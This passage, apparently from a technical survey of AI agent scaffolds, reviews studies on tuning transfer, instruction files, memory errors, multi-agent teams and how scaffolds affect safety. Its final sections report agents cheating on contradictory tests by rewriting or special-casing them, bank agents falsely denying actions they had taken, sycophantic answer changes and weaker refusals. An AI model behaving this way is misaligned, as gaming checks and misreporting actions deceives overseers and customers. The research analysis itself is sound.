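| Tested on | Untuned scaffold | Meta-Harness, tuned on the other benchmark | Harmony Harness, tuned on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 |
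| SecRepoBench | 46.7 | 36.7 | 70.0 |

When tuning was transferred between two benchmarks, Meta-Harness, an earlier automatic tuning method, made the agent perform worse than no tuning in both directions. Harmony Harness stores general improvements separately from benchmark-specific fixes and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. With only those improvements, the agent scored close to the 76.7 it reached when tuned directly on SecRepoBench.

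The scores are consistent with test sets of about 28 and 30 tasks. If so, Meta-Harness's loss on BaxBench would be a single task. Harmony Harness's gains would be four and seven tasks, which is more convincing but still a small sample. On CWEval, a third benchmark with a different format, the scaffold made code much more secure but somewhat less likely to work.

*TransHarness* likewise finds that edits that improve results on the tasks used for tuning can worsen them on a new benchmark. The risk is greater for a strong agent in a mature scaffold, because an edit has to fix a failure without disrupting the many things the agent already does well. An accurate critic harmed good agents for the same reason. *TransHarness* takes this risk into account when tuning, and reports gains for strong models on two benchmarks outside its tuning set, in both light and mature scaffolds.

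Gains probably transfer more easily between related tasks. *Evo²* (2026) moved scaffolds among three coding benchmarks without further tuning and found that the improvements remained useful. Its scaffolds transferred better than those of competing methods in five of the six directions between benchmarks.

### From one model to another

A scaffold tuned for one model may contain fixes for faults that another model doesn't have, or wording that another model takes too literally. The skill that made GPT-5.6 Sol fill its answer field with a worksheet is an example. Some scaffolds do carry over, such as SWE-agent's interface, which worked nearly as well with a second model.

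*Evo-Bench* describes the scaffolds its models wrote as highly transferable between models, but its experiment doesn't test this directly. When Huang and colleagues changed the model that does the tasks, they had the editing models develop a new scaffold for it. This shows that the editing process works for several models, but not that a scaffold developed for one model works with another. Even a scaffold developed for a particular model can make it worse at some tasks. With GLM-5.2 doing the tasks, the scaffold Qwen3.7-Max wrote for it raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the general assistance score from 73.4 to 46.9. *HarnessOpt-Bench* used one model per benchmark, so it doesn't test transfer between models either.

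*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing scaffolds across ten models and found none that was best for all ten. A builder who changes models therefore can't assume that the old scaffold is still the right one.

### Training with the scaffold in place

Further training also turns a model into a slightly different one. At the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, presented a study of whether the scaffold should already be present during that training. They used ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, with three levels of scaffold:

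- The sparse scaffold describes each tool in one line and shows the model only what it observes.
- The middle scaffold also lists the tools that would work at each step.
- The rich scaffold adds full descriptions of when and why to use each tool, and a reminder of what the agent is carrying.

The experiments tested models in four situations: without training, after training on the same kinds of task, after training on only some kinds of task, and after training followed by a change to the tools. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

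| Training and test | Sparse | Middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.4% | 16.1% | 29.0% |
| Trained and tested with the same scaffold | 55.6% | 76.2% | 77.9% |
| Trained with the sparse scaffold, tested with the one shown | 55.6% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Same scaffold, but tools renamed for the test | 54.3% | 78.2% | 74.8% |
| Same scaffold, but 13 tools merged into five for the test | 2.7% | 63.6% | 53.0% |
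| Same scaffold, but trained only on tasks with two objects | 33.1% | 36.1% | 50.6% |

Before training, the rich scaffold raised the model's success rate by almost 22 points. After training with the sparse scaffold, adding the rich one made no difference, probably because training rewards a model for acting on the prompts it is given. A model trained without a list of valid tools doesn't learn to use one, and its behavior is fixed by the end of training.

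For example, in tasks such as examining a book under a lamp, the rich scaffold explains that the agent must turn on the lamp while holding the object. The model trained with that explanation succeeded 86% of the time. The model trained without it never succeeded, even with the explanation in its prompt. Before training, the model had succeeded 18% of the time with the sparse scaffold.

Models showed similar habits with the merged tools. Training with the sparse scaffold made the model worse at using the merged tools (2.7%, against 13.5% before training). Under a second training method, which gives credit to individual steps, models trained with the sparse or middle scaffold made up plausible tool names, and at least three-quarters of their calls were invalid. With the rich scaffold, 95.7% of calls had a valid form, but many were impossible at that moment.

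The loss from adding a scaffold only after training depends on the training method. Under the second method, the 7B model already scored 81.0% with the sparse scaffold, and adding a richer one after training left it only 3 to 5 points behind a model trained with the richer one. Across both methods and both model sizes, adding a scaffold after training gave at most about a quarter of the benefit of training with it. Extra training using a fifth of the original training budget raised the 3B model's score with the rich scaffold from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for training with it from the start.

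Kim and colleagues also say in their conference abstract that training has no effect on the smaller model without a scaffold. Their results support this only for training on tasks of medium difficulty. After training on the full set of tasks, the smaller model reached 56.0% even with the sparse scaffold, and training on the hardest tasks failed with all three scaffolds.

The finding applies to small models trained for a narrow job. A scaffold can still help a finished commercial model. GPT-5 Mini, which Kim and colleagues did not train, rose from 28.1% with the sparse scaffold to 68.3% with the rich one. Some of the rich scaffold's help was information from the simulator about which actions would work, which a real environment may not provide. The finding may also explain why keeping the private reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol so much on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI trains its models with access to that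 reasoning, so keeping it restored the conditions the model was trained under.

### Checking that a gain is real

The simplest safeguard is to tune on some tasks and report the score on others. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tunes on 50 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and reports results on the remaining 450. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) splits the public ARC-AGI-3 games, using five for development and 20 for testing. This safeguard works only if the held-out tasks play no part in choosing the prompt or scaffold. A builder who tries all twenty prompts on the held-out tasks and reports the best score ends up at 63% again.

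Running the winner again also removes much of the luck from its score. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a model proposes two edits per round, and each is run four times on 48 tasks. The better acceptable edit is then run four more times, and the next round's edits must beat the score from those runs rather than its original score.

Testing how far a gain carries over requires changing the benchmark or the model, not just the individual tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tunes a scaffold on five benchmarks and tests it on five others. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) freezes its scaffold and runs it with 17 other open models and three commercial ones. Testing the worksheet skill on even one more model could have revealed that it was dangerous.

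Removing one part of a scaffold at a time shows which parts produce the gain. The game-playing scaffold in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* scored 63.5% with a briefing and a map, and 59.4% without them. Most of the score evidently didn't depend on those two aids, but each version was run only once, so the 4-point difference could be chance.

This test can mislead when two parts do the same job. The full scaffold also asks for short answers, so removing the 18-word SQuAD skill from it would barely change the score, and a builder might conclude that short-answer instructions hardly matter. The test therefore has to remove overlapping parts together as well as separately.

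## How scaffolds can make agents work worse

Removing part of a scaffold sometimes raises the agent's score. This was true of the worksheet skill that ruined GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and the critic that interrupted runs that were going well. Other parts do less obvious damage. They may use up space the agent needs for the task, make it do unnecessary work, or preserve a mistake long after the agent should have noticed it.

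### Parts that interfere with one another

Builders often combine planning, memory and self-checks on the assumption that each can only help. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this by running agents with every combination of five parts, each a short block of text in the prompt:

- Planning tells the agent to plan its next steps before each action.
- Tool use defines the agent's commands, such as searching and submitting an answer.
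- Memory tells it to keep track of what it has found and what is missing.
- Structured reasoning gives it a fixed format for evidence, gaps and next steps.
- Reflection tells it to review its progress after each observation.

Each of the five parts can be included or left out, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The agents could take at most four steps per question. The questions came from HotpotQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows four of the combinations for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Scores are out of 100, and on HotpotQA they measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. The first column of scores shows averages over ten runs, and the others show single runs.

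| Parts in the prompt | HotpotQA, 8 billion parameters | GSM8K, 8 billion | HotpotQA, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 23.3 | 22 | 36.9 |
| Tool use, reflection | 19.3 | 33 | 44.1 |
| Tool use, reflection, structured reasoning | 22.0 | 43 | 44.1 |
| All five | 17.7 | 24 | 37.2 |

On HotpotQA, the small model scored 5.6 points higher with tool use alone than with all five scaffold parts, a gap that chance would not easily explain. On GSM8K, a combination of three parts scored 19 points higher than all five, but that lead is probably overstated because the combination was the best of 32 in a single run. Reflection hurt the small model on HotpotQA and helped the large one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.6 with tool use alone and 39.8 with all five parts, so adding the other four made practically no difference.

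Liu then asked whether the effects of the parts simply add up. The simplest formula for a combination *S* is

$$\text{score}(S) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i$$

Here *sᵢ* is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if absent, and *wᵢ* is the number of points the part adds or subtracts. A longer formula has an extra term for each of the ten pairs of parts. Liu fitted both formulas to the small model's HotpotQA scores, leaving out one combination at a time and predicting its score from the rest. The simple formula predicted 87% of the variation and the longer one 75%, so Liu concludes that the effects are mostly additive.

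This conclusion is weaker than it looks because tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, as calculated from Liu's 32 scores. Combinations with tool use averaged 20 points, and those without it averaged 4. The tool text includes the command for submitting an answer, so an agent without that text could hardly score well. The formula's success is therefore weak evidence about how the other four parts affect one another, and at least two of them do seem to interact. Over the ten runs, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 1.8 points, and adding reflection instead lowered it by 4.0. Adding both lowered it by only 1.3 points, rather than the 5.8 expected if the losses added up.

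Liu does not establish why the parts interfere. To rule out length as the cause, Liu replaced the parts with meaningless text of the same length, and the score fell to about 3. But an agent without tool use also scores about 3, so the filler had apparently replaced the tool text too. A better test would keep the tool text and add filler. The limit of 256 tokens per step is another possible cause. If the agent used them on a plan and a self-review, it might never get to its next action, and the log would contain steps that break off before any command.

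Liu recovered some of the loss by rearranging the parts. Liu also reworded them in three ways, but tool use alone still beat all five parts together. Choosing a smaller set of parts worked better. Liu warns that adding one part at a time can miss the best set and gives GSM8K as the example, but the scores in the table contradict that example. On GSM8K, reflection raised the score from 22 to 33, and adding structured reasoning raised it to 43, the best result, so a builder who kept each part that helped would have found the best set.

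### Instructions the agent follows too well

Many software projects now contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file for the date library might describe the folders, name the command that runs the tests and set formatting rules. Makers of coding agents recommend these files, and more than 60,000 public projects have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files such as AGENTS.md help coding agents. They ran four models in their usual coding products on SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, while raising the cost by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised the success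 rate by 2.4 points and the cost by about 19%. The cost increase from generated files is clearly distinguishable from chance, but none of the changes in success rate is.

The agents did follow the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python projects, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more tokens for reasoning, but the additional work rarely turned a failure into a success. Some of it may still have been worthwhile, since the benchmark measures only whether the code passes its tests, not whether it follows the project's conventions.

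A builder can find this kind of waste by comparing logs of runs with and without the file. Most generated files described the project's layout, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that these descriptions did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before first opening or editing a file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with the file, partly because it searched for the file and read it several times, although the text was already in its prompt.

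Rewriting the files did not solve the problem. Files written by stronger models raised success by 2 points on one set of tasks but lowered it by 3 on the other. Changing the prompt that generated the files or removing particular kinds of instruction had no consistent effect. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files for now and write down only requirements that an agent would not find elsewhere in the project.

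In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) looked at why the files add so little. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted up to 17 tasks from three projects, either without the instruction file, with all of it in the prompt, or with a hint to consult reference pages. Claude Code succeeded in 53% to 56% of runs and Codex in 53% to 59%, with no clear pattern. The sample is so small that the experiment would miss even a true difference of 30 points more than 40% of the time. In one failure, the agent needed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after the server had rejected the token. The instruction file contained nothing that would have corrected this choice.

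One of the files did save time. The file for the project opshin included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the reference page. The average attempt took 34 minutes with either the file or the page, down from 45 with neither. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, it is based on five tasks, and Codex was no faster. But it is plausible that a short warning is worth including when the agent would otherwise have to wait 20 minutes to find out how slow the tests are.

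The evidence on cost is also mixed. Khatri cites an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files made Codex faster and reduced its output. Whether a file saves or wastes money could therefore vary between projects, depending on what it tells the agent to do.

Longer prompts also make conflicts more likely, as with Claude Code's old rules on comments. In a log, a conflict would appear as the agent reasoning about the rules themselves. Instructions can also have more influence than their writer intended. For example, the phrase "museum quality" pushed web designs towards one look. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends starting with a minimal prompt and adding instructions only for failures that appear in testing. It also warns that an agent can't be expected to choose between two overlapping tools if a human engineer couldn't. Anthropic offers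 no measurements to support this advice, but the advice fits the results on instruction files.

### Mistakes that memory preserves

Memory helps an agent that works for longer than its context window allows, but it can also preserve false statements. Suppose the coding agent wrongly concludes that the date library's error is in the return line and records this in its notes. Compaction may then remove the test output that would have cast doubt on the conclusion, and the agent may keep editing the return line because the conclusion is still in its notes.

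Something similar happened when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that takes people dozens of hours. Google describes the results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The scaffold, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, replaced the record of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The model also kept a list of goals, which it could change freely.

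In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea instead. The model confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Google calls the wider problem "context poisoning", in which false statements about the game spread through the goals and summaries and take a very long time to remove. Because the same error appears in several places, each copy seems to confirm the others.

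This is fairly easy to recognise in a log. The same claim appears in one summary after another despite repeated evidence against it in the game, and the agent repeats an action that has already failed. For example, Gemini proposed entering and leaving a house in the hope that a guard would move. It also sometimes got its whole team defeated on purpose to return to a healing centre, although defeat costs the player half their money.

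To catch such errors, Zhang's scaffold included a critic, another copy of Gemini that reviewed the play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. But the critic had the same context and training as the player, so it could share the player's false beliefs. Zhang's page about the project, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), warns that the critic's advice "can often be incorrect or incomplete", and Google reports that it caused some of the fixations. *Research Notes*, an account of three models playing Pokémon Red, describes a similar critic that was sometimes very helpful in getting the player out of pointless loops but occasionally picked up a false belief from the main conversation. A critic that saw only the game's current state, not the player's summaries, might avoid this, although it would still have the same training.

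For a second run, Zhang told the model to act as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and the locations of items. This partly worked, and the agent avoided several of the false beliefs that came from other Pokémon games. But the instruction applied to true memories as well as false ones, and *Gemini 2.5* suggests that it hurt the agent in a few critical places where real knowledge of the game would have helped. The second run took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. It is unclear how much of the speedup came from the instruction, because the second run also used a newer version of the model, and Zhang was still building the scaffold during the first.

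Zhang's scaffold stored the map more reliably than the goals. Whenever the player explored a square, ordinary code read the square's type from the game's memory and recorded it with a count of visits. The model could therefore misread the map but not add false squares to it. This suggests using control code to record checkable facts and keeping the model's notes for plans and guesses. In the date library, the scaffold could attach the latest test output to every summary, so a mistaken note would always appear beside the evidence against it. Nobody tested the map separately, so its contribution is unknown.

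Zhang also kept repairing the scaffold as problems appeared. In a paper with Zhang, Karten reports that with this approach the agent completed Pokémon Blue, Pokémon Crystal, and a harder version of Pokémon Yellow, and that it finished Crystal without losing a battle. A person watching for recurring errors was an important part of the remedy in these games.

Leaving out summaries can also cause problems. When Gemini's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though Google describes this as an anecdotal observation. Notes can be very useful. Anthropic reports that Claude, while playing Pokémon, used its own notes to keep maps and exact tallies over thousands of steps and to resume in-game training sessions after its context had been cleared.

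### Agents that get in each other's way

A builder can also divide a task among several agents so that they can search in several directions at once. But the agents have to share their findings through messages, and each message leaves out some information.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models on six benchmarks and keeping the tools and prompts the same. In the simplest team, the agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them. In the other two, the agents discuss the task with one another, one with a coordinator and one without. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

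| Benchmark | Single agent | Separate agents | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

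The financial questions are easy to split among agents. One agent can read company filings while another searches the news and a third looks at the effect on operations, and the coordinator needs only their conclusions. Crafting in Minecraft can't be split this way, because each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes one turn and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had substantial work to do.

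In the log of such a run, agents would repeat one another's searches or send messages that contain nothing new. Across all the benchmarks, teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Teams that combined a coordinator with discussion among the agents took 44.3 turns. In those teams, 12.4% of errors or failures were of a kind that only teams have, such as misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments, compared with 1.8% in teams with only a coordinator.

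The paper's most striking figures on how errors spread are easy to misread. It reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that a team fails 17 times as often. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the failure rate rose by a factor of

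$$\frac{63.0}{53.4} \approx 1.18$$

With a coordinator that checked results before combining them, the failure rate was almost the same as for a single agent, so the checking helped. On PlanCraft, it raised the success rate from 17% to 28%, but that was still only half the single agent's rate, so using a single agent was better there. The separate agents were also an unusually weak design, because the scaffold didn't even take a vote among their answers.

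It is less clear how much of the gain on the financial questions came from teamwork. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that every design had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they also report that teams with a coordinator had about a third as many successes per token as single agents, with almost the same overall success rate. Those two results imply that the teams used about three times as many tokens, which conflicts with the equal budget. If they did, the extra computation could explain part of the improvement from 35% to 63%, although it did not help on PlanCraft.

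One proposed rule for deciding in advance whether to use a team of agents is that a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. PlanCraft and SWE-bench fit this rule, but on Terminal-Bench the single agent was well below the threshold and adding a coordinator still lowered the score. The effect behind the threshold is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for all the tasks coming from six benchmarks. Whether the parts of a task depend on one another is probably a better guide than the single agent's score.

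A team can also be worth using because it saves space in the main agent's context window. Anthropic describes subagents that each use tens of thousands of tokens to investigate a question but return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the main agent doesn't have to read every page they opened. It reports that this arrangement did substantially better than a single agent on complex research, where the searches can run in parallel.

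Adding more agents to a useful team eventually stops helping. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' tests on teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

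## How scaffolds change honesty, rule-following and safety

Developers often test a model's safety by asking it questions directly. An agent built on that model gets different inputs, and a scaffold may split the agent's task into pieces, criticise its answers or carry out its commands. A model that behaves well when questioned may therefore behave differently as an agent.

### Safety questions inside three scaffolds

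Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. The third uses opinion questions to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The fourth tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.

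The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. In the second, a critic (the same model with a different prompt) reviewed each answer, and the model could revise it once. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split a question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results.

| How the model received the question | Safe answers, all benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Directly | 75.9% |
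| ReAct loop | 75.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

The first two scaffolds changed the average by less than a point, well within the two-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. One of the six models, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped build the test software. When Gringras excluded that model, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points.

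Much of this loss comes from how map-reduce delivered the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the answer options almost never reached the calls that worked on the sub-questions, only the final call. In many BBQ questions, the right choice is that the passage doesn't give the answer, and a model working on a fragment of the question may not account for that possibility.

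Gringras tested this explanation on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA by adding the options to every sub-question. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

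Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them (about 60%). Restoring them recovered nearly all of the loss for Opus and none for Llama 4. The restored version also told the model to take the options into account, and that reminder may have helped by itself. So missing options explain much, but not all, of the loss on these two benchmarks.

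Lost options can't explain a change on the fourth benchmark, which has no options. Under map-reduce, Llama 4 refused 83.2% of dangerous requests, down from 94.4%. Perhaps the pieces of a dangerous request look harmless separately. Whatever the reason, the system would behave differently for a user, and the improved average on that benchmark hides this.

The format of a question can matter more than the scaffold. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. A program read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the 20-point gap may come from the grading. A developer who compared a model's multiple-choice score with an agent's open-ended score could easily mistake this gap for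 an effect of the scaffold.

### Averages that conceal harm

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. But the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% when it answered directly to 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4's share rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. These results cover five models because the wrong version of Gemini had answered this part of the test.

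The sub-questions may explain this. Each item describes a user with certain views before asking for the model's opinion. Opus repeated those views in its sub-questions about half the time, and resisted the user in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% when it left the views out. Llama 4 repeated them in about a quarter of cases and showed a similar difference. Whether splitting a question weakens the pressure to agree may therefore depend on whether the sub-questions repeat the user's views. However, Gringras did not vary the wording experimentally, and models may be more likely to mention the user's views on items where they are already most inclined to agree.

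The critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. Its prompt told it to look for bias, among other faults, and the revised answers apparently avoided conclusions that the passage supported. The critic's average effect was small because gains on TruthfulQA and the sycophancy questions offset this loss.

A further experiment shows that the wording of review instructions can cause such effects. Gringras kept the number of model calls at four and changed only the instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by at most 4 points. With the strongest warnings about bias, it fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Equally strong warnings about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by as much as 18.7 points. On BBQ, the models followed an instruction further than was useful, like the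 coding agents that ran extra tests because a file told them to.

### Asking the model to think again

Scaffolds often send a model's answer back to it for reconsideration. Jittham (2026) argues in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* that each such turn gives the model another chance to drift towards agreement. Six models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, with 100 of each, first without a follow-up and then under three kinds of further interaction.

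Jittham mainly measures the share of reviews that a model calls truthful. The table gives the average increase in this share from its single-turn level, calculated from each model's results.

| What followed the first answer | Increase in "truthful" verdicts |
|---|---|
| The user asks whether the model is sure | 3.0 points |
| The model lists reasons for and against, then decides | 6.1 points |
| The user says the answer is wrong | 11.2 points |

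The paper reports a rise of 12.8 points for the last condition, but its figures for the six models average 11.2. More importantly, calling a review truthful isn't the same as agreeing with the user. The user contradicted whatever the model had said, so a model that had called a review truthful was told the review was fake. If the model then changed its verdict to agree, the share of "truthful" verdicts fell.

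How often the models changed their answers is a better measure of giving in. They changed 4% to 11% of answers after a neutral question and 15.5% to 34% after a contradiction. On average, contradiction turned 19.4% of all answers from right to wrong and about 6% from wrong to right. That should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall from the single-turn test is 6.3 points. These figures are consistent only if the models' first answers were about 7 points more accurate in the contradiction condition than in the single-turn test. Both results suggest that contradiction lowers accuracy, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

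Only two of the three conditions resemble what a scaffold does by default. The largest effect came from the third, in which a user insisted that the model was wrong, and users can do that in an ordinary chat. The neutral question and the self-review had smaller effects, and some answers might have changed anyway if the models had judged the same reviews twice. The models, which include GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old, and none had tools or a task to carry out. The study is a reason to test review steps for this problem, but it doesn't show that agents in general become more sycophantic as they work.

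### Banking rules and executed actions

The models in both studies answered questions. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) instead tested how agents acted in a simulated bank with rules modelled largely on European law. Customers asked for refunds, transfers or withdrawals from loans, and some of these requests broke the rules. A case counted as correct if the agent took every required action and no forbidden ones.

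Four open models worked through 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. One scaffold was a pipeline in which ordinary code looked up the relevant records and the model returned a list of actions and a message to the customer. The other four were tool loops. One was plain, one made the agent search for the rules, one added a long customer history, and one had a reviewer, running on the same model as the agent, that could block actions and messages.

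| Model | Pipeline | Plain loop | Rules by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All four | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

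The averages vary by less than 5 points, but Qwen's scores vary by 11.5. Of the four models, Qwen was the most compliant when the scaffold included a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. The differences between scaffolds are statistically significant for Qwen and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but not for the other two. A direct test of whether scaffolds affect the models differently fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07), so the exact order could change in another run. Still, Qwen's change in rank is a reason to be cautious about results from a single scaffold.

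Some failures came fairly clearly from the scaffold. When a search failed to find a relevant rule, agents broke the rules in 17.1% of cases, compared with 10.3% when it succeeded. Other failures came from the models. Agents in every scaffold struggled with rules that required them to count days, such as the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. Adding the reviewer did not improve the success rate on these withdrawals, which stayed at 66.7%, presumably because the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way. A few lines of ordinary code could count the days reliably.

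The reviewer reduced violations overall, from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases. It removed 24 of about 60 violations and added four in cases that had gone well without it, a far better ratio than that of the critic in *The Intervention Paradox*. One likely reason is that the reviewer had a written rulebook and judged a specific action before it took effect, whereas the critic had to predict whether a whole run would fail. The reviewer didn't make agents refuse more legitimate requests, although it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens.

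Huyut found that in 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had taken. Typically, it processed a withdrawal after the deadline and then wrote that the deadline had passed and it couldn't help, so anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

The scaffold produced at least some of these cases, though they may look like lies. The rate was highest, at 41%, in the pipeline, where the model had to write its list of actions before its message. In several cases the model noticed its mistake about the dates while writing the message, but the withdrawal was already on the list, and the software carried out the list and sent the message. Letting the model reason before it commits to an action might prevent this, but Huyut had switched reasoning off. The customers' second messages were also scripted as if the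 agent had refused, which may have encouraged the false denials.

The bank was a simulation, some of its rules were stricter than the law, and the models were moderately sized, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents. Scaffolds also don't always matter this much. Huyut cites a test by Hu and colleagues in which coding agents committed harmful violations at nearly the same rate in three frameworks.

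### When passing the tests means cheating

A scaffold that reports failures lets the agent correct them, but the agent can also game that feedback. When a model pursues a measure of success in unintended ways during use, without further training, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. The term goes back to a 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who traced the behaviour to feedback loops. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, another early study, found that reflecting on earlier attempts could be enough to make models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview start gaming tasks.

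To measure how often agents cheat, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In the date library, the specification might set a booking's length at 30 days while the test requires 31. An honest agent can't pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

Some agents rewrote the test, although the prompt forbade it. Others made the program recognise the test and return the expected answer, or count the test's calls to a function and change the result accordingly. GPT-5 once created an object that evaluated as equal to any text the test compared it with.

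The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated on a set of self-contained problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of them with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. OpenAI's o3 went from over 85% to 33%. None of the wordings significantly changed scores on the original, solvable problems. But the loosest prompt also told the model to pass all the tests, so some of what was counted as cheating with that prompt was an attempt to follow an impossible instruction.

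On larger tasks from SWE-bench, strict wording helped much less. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests, compared with 66% under looser instructions. The scaffold was partly responsible, because it required the agent to continue for a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failed submissions, even though the prompt told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test. When Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1, so its effect also depends on the model.

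This result resembles Rodionov's finding that agents play games somewhat better when they are allowed to stop and report a difficulty. It also shows why an instruction to stop may fail if the control code gives the agent no way to stop.

Feedback itself had a smaller effect. Allowing repeated submissions raised the models' average success rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. A fuller scaffold, with an editor and other tools, also tended to increase cheating. On SWE-bench it improved legitimate performance too, so part of the increase may have come from the agent being more capable overall. On the self-contained problems, however, most models cheated more with it even when their legitimate scores fell.

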